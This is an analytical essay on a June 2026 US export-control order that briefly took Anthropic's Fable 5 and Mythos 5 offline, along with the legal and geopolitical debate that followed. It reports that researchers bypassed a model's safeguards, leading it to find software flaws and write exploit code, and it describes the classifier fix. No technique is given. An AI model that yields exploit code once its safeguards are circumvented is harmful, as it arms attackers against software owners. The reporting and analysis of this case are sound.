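| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
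| 23 June | A software company sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

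Most of what is known about the next few hours comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the administration on Thursday 11 June, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), an interview with the former White House official Chris McGuire. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Press accounts cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* describe a ninety-minute ultimatum based on evidence that the government did not disclose.

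The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

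Two weeks later, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. After the department lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work the company was already doing with federal testers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

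### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

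Anthropic ran these tests itself and had the most to gain from the result. Its first statement also mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and the exploit code appeared in its fuller account on 30 June. But other evidence also supports the result. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research. The government has published no comparable tests to support its account.

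Anthropic was therefore probably right about what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Officials may have been more worried about what someone could do next with the same method. The model comparison can't show that, although British government testers needed days of expert work to get Fable 5 to complete even part of a cyberattack.

There are other explanations for the order. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds a claim that the company had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications firm without White House permission. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government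 lifted the controls after Anthropic improved a classifier, which fits a dispute about the bypass better than a worry about who had already used Mythos.

The new classifier blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique, though it interrupts routine programming more often. Anthropic says that federal testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Blocked requests go automatically to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code as the original model. The fix may still be useful as a wider safety margin, because it makes it harder to develop a minor bypass into a serious one.

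### Is using a served model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had previously sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said the letter was not a new tool, but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

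Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

The order covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the United States. The second part relied on the deemed export rule, which had worried Peter Junger in the 1990s. The rule is a reasonable fit for an Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights. It is a poor fit for an ordinary user, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay explains:

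1. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code.
2. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that merely being able to get at a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
3. Someone using Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, and never sees the weights, the design or the source code.
4. The department had already classified cloud computing, in which customers use somebody else's computers over the internet, as a service outside the export rules.

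Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software.

The government could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. *Harvard Law Review* counters that the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though people can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Even if a court accepted the distillation argument, that argument would better justify limiting the millions of requests that distillation takes than banning every individual user.

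Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answer might count as technology under export law if it helped someone build a hacking tool. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would support a much narrower order than the department's, which restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

Officials may have chosen export law because nothing else worked as quickly. Christakis notes that the president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they exempt informational materials. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall an AI model as it might recall a drug. If officials wanted Fable 5 offline for everyone, as press reports suggest, the ban on foreigners was a by-product of using export law.

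Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order applied to a French hospital's security team but not to an American criminal. It also covered some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order locked out most of the leading laboratories' engineers, because up to 70% of their technical staff were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

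In theory, Americans were still free to use Fable 5, as they had been free to use strong encryption in the 1990s, but in both cases a rule about foreigners limited what Americans could get. Software companies had often sold everyone the weak export version because a second version cost too much, while Anthropic had no way to offer a separate American version.

Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that one Anthropic customer, an American firm with Canadian developers, had challenged the order in court. The firm, Legion LegalTech, makes document-drafting and case-management software for lawyers. According to *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it in the meantime. Anthropic did not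 join the suit.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for an injunction to stop and made a ruling on the main question less likely. Something similar happened to the encryption cases when the Commerce Department rewrote its rules in January 2000.

### Voluntary review and the charge of licensing

June's Executive Order 14409 had set up a gentler process. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* warns developers that, because the test is secret, they may have to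 ask the government whether their models are covered.

Government testing was not new, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to give NIST access to major models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The executive order expressly barred its use to create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without some statutory basis, and the order did not claim one.

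Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

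The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, but people with other views have reached similar conclusions. McGuire, who wants more AI regulation, also thought the June order showed that the voluntary system was effectively mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

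The charge of licensing in practice seems fair for the summer of 2026. OpenAI agreed to the delay, and the executive order contains no penalty for refusing, but the company had just watched the government take a competitor's product offline in one evening, so its choice was hardly free.

Later events are harder to judge. The administration finished its framework in early August and decided to keep it secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one person's criticism. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still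 refusing to release details.

AI developers know less about what will qualify for export than software companies did in 1992, when a vendor could read the conditions for the 40-bit fast track and tell in advance whether its product met them. The munitions list is a closer parallel, because it let officials refuse an export on very general grounds. Secrecy is easier to justify for AI than it was for a limit on key length, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published hacking test. But that doesn't explain why the government also has to keep the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and any right of appeal secret.

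The secrecy also makes it hard to tell what would count as a reason to restrict a model. Hoefer describes two possible standards. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available products do not. Under a capability standard, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting the model, even if other products already offer it. The incremental standard avoids burdensome controls that deny attackers nothing. Supporters of the capability standard reply that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The capability standard is also much easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

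Neither standard fits the June order well. If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported bypass gave people nothing they couldn't already get. A capability standard would also have covered GPT-5.5, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests it may have been moving towards a capability standard. President Clinton made a similar move for encryption in 1996, when he removed the duty to consider foreign availability.

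### The case that the order repeats the 1990s

Woodward and Rogoyski count the encryption controls of the 1990s as a failure and see the same problem in open-weight models, which people can copy and share at almost no cost. That judgement is too simple, since the controls probably delayed the spread of encryption in ordinary products. Their argument about how customers respond when a supplier shows that it can cut them off is more useful.

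Woodward and Rogoyski's other precedent is GPS, the American navigation system. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, much as it weakened exported encryption. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, while China developed BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even allies duplicated GPS because no American assurance could be fully credible. They think assurances about AI are even harder to make credible, because the suppliers are private companies with obligations to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

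The three technologies differ in ways that affect how quickly substitutes appear:

| | Encryption program | GPS | Served AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier withdraw it from existing users? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can build a rival? | A competent programmer | A large country or group of countries | A few well-funded companies |
| How can one rival serve everyone? | People copy it | Satellites broadcast it | People copy it, if the developer publishes the weights |

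GPS is the closer match to AI in cost and in the supplier's power to withdraw the product. Galileo is the most relevant of its three rivals, because Russia and China had military reasons to want their own satellites regardless of what Washington promised. GPS remained in use alongside Galileo, and many phones now use several systems together. The rivals mainly reduced America's power to cut other countries off from satellite navigation. If AI followed the same pattern, the United States could lose much of its power to cut off other countries' access while its companies kept most of their customers.

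Graylin and Rosenwasser think customers are already moving to other models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

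The timing of these events doesn't support all of that argument. Z.AI must already have been developing GLM-5.2 when the order was issued, so the order can at most have affected when the company released the model and how it advertised it. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before June, since it began in late 2024. OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, and low prices would attract them even without US restrictions. Sakana's advertising is better evidence, because it shows that a competitor thought the fear of being cut off would attract customers. But Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures for customers who left Claude after 12 June.

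Legion's lawsuit suggests that some customers had no equally good substitute for Fable 5. Legion sued to regain access to the model and claimed that losing it threatened the company's existence. A company seeking an injunction has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but Legion could hardly have made that claim if an open-weight model had worked as well.

Governments may respond more strongly than individual customers. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and French politicians from across the spectrum called for more independence. Froman expects other countries to choose between American models that they might lose and weaker domestic or Chinese ones. Christakis agrees that Europe depends on American models but denies that it would be better off without them, because its banks and hospitals need the best available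 tools to find flaws in their own software. So far, the evidence that the order pushed people to other suppliers is mostly statements and advertising. Only six months have passed since the order, and any large shift would take longer than that to become clear.

### The case that a served model is different

The June order cut off people who were already using the technology, which the encryption controls never could. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users within hours, whereas people abroad kept using their copies of PGP during the more than a year that prosecutors spent investigating its release. Reddie describes the export of a served model as access to its abilities rather than possession of the technology.

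The shutdown also blocked every harmless request, when a classifier that wrongly blocks even 1% of them is already a nuisance. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and almost none of them had anything to do with the bypass. If the danger was the flaws in the Amazon report, the shutdown also prevented very little, because an attacker could find the same flaws with GPT-5.5.

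McGuire criticises this order as chaotic but argues for controls more broadly. Only three American companies were building models at this level, few enough for the government to work with each of them. McGuire thinks that a large lead over China would give officials time to write sensible rules, and that without that lead they have to improvise. Just Security is more sceptical. It accepts that export controls may gain time but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI.

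Officials had not made good use of the time they had. They had known about Mythos's hacking abilities since April, but their framework was not due until August. That supports McGuire's criticism of the process more than it supports the hope that a longer lead would produce better rules.

McGuire's system also requires every company making such models to be within American jurisdiction and willing to cooperate, which Chinese companies are not. In June, McGuire could not see how an administration that had restricted Fable 5 would tolerate an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, and guessed that one might arrive in about eight months. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

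The US government can still make such models harder for Americans to use. According to Lawfare, it considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. None of these measures would remove copies people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have published weights, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain.

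The best argument for withholding a served model is that defenders can use the delay. Early access to Mythos Preview had already helped organisations find thousands of flaws before attackers had anything similar. That benefit depends on giving the model to defenders while keeping it from everyone else, but for two weeks the June order kept Mythos 5 from defenders as well. The second letter allowed American organisations access, but foreign partners had to wait longer.

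If open-weight models take about six months to catch up in cyberattack capability, the 14 lost days were about 8% of the period in which defenders have better models than attackers can download. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the order did not restrict Anthropic's older models, presumably including Mythos Preview.
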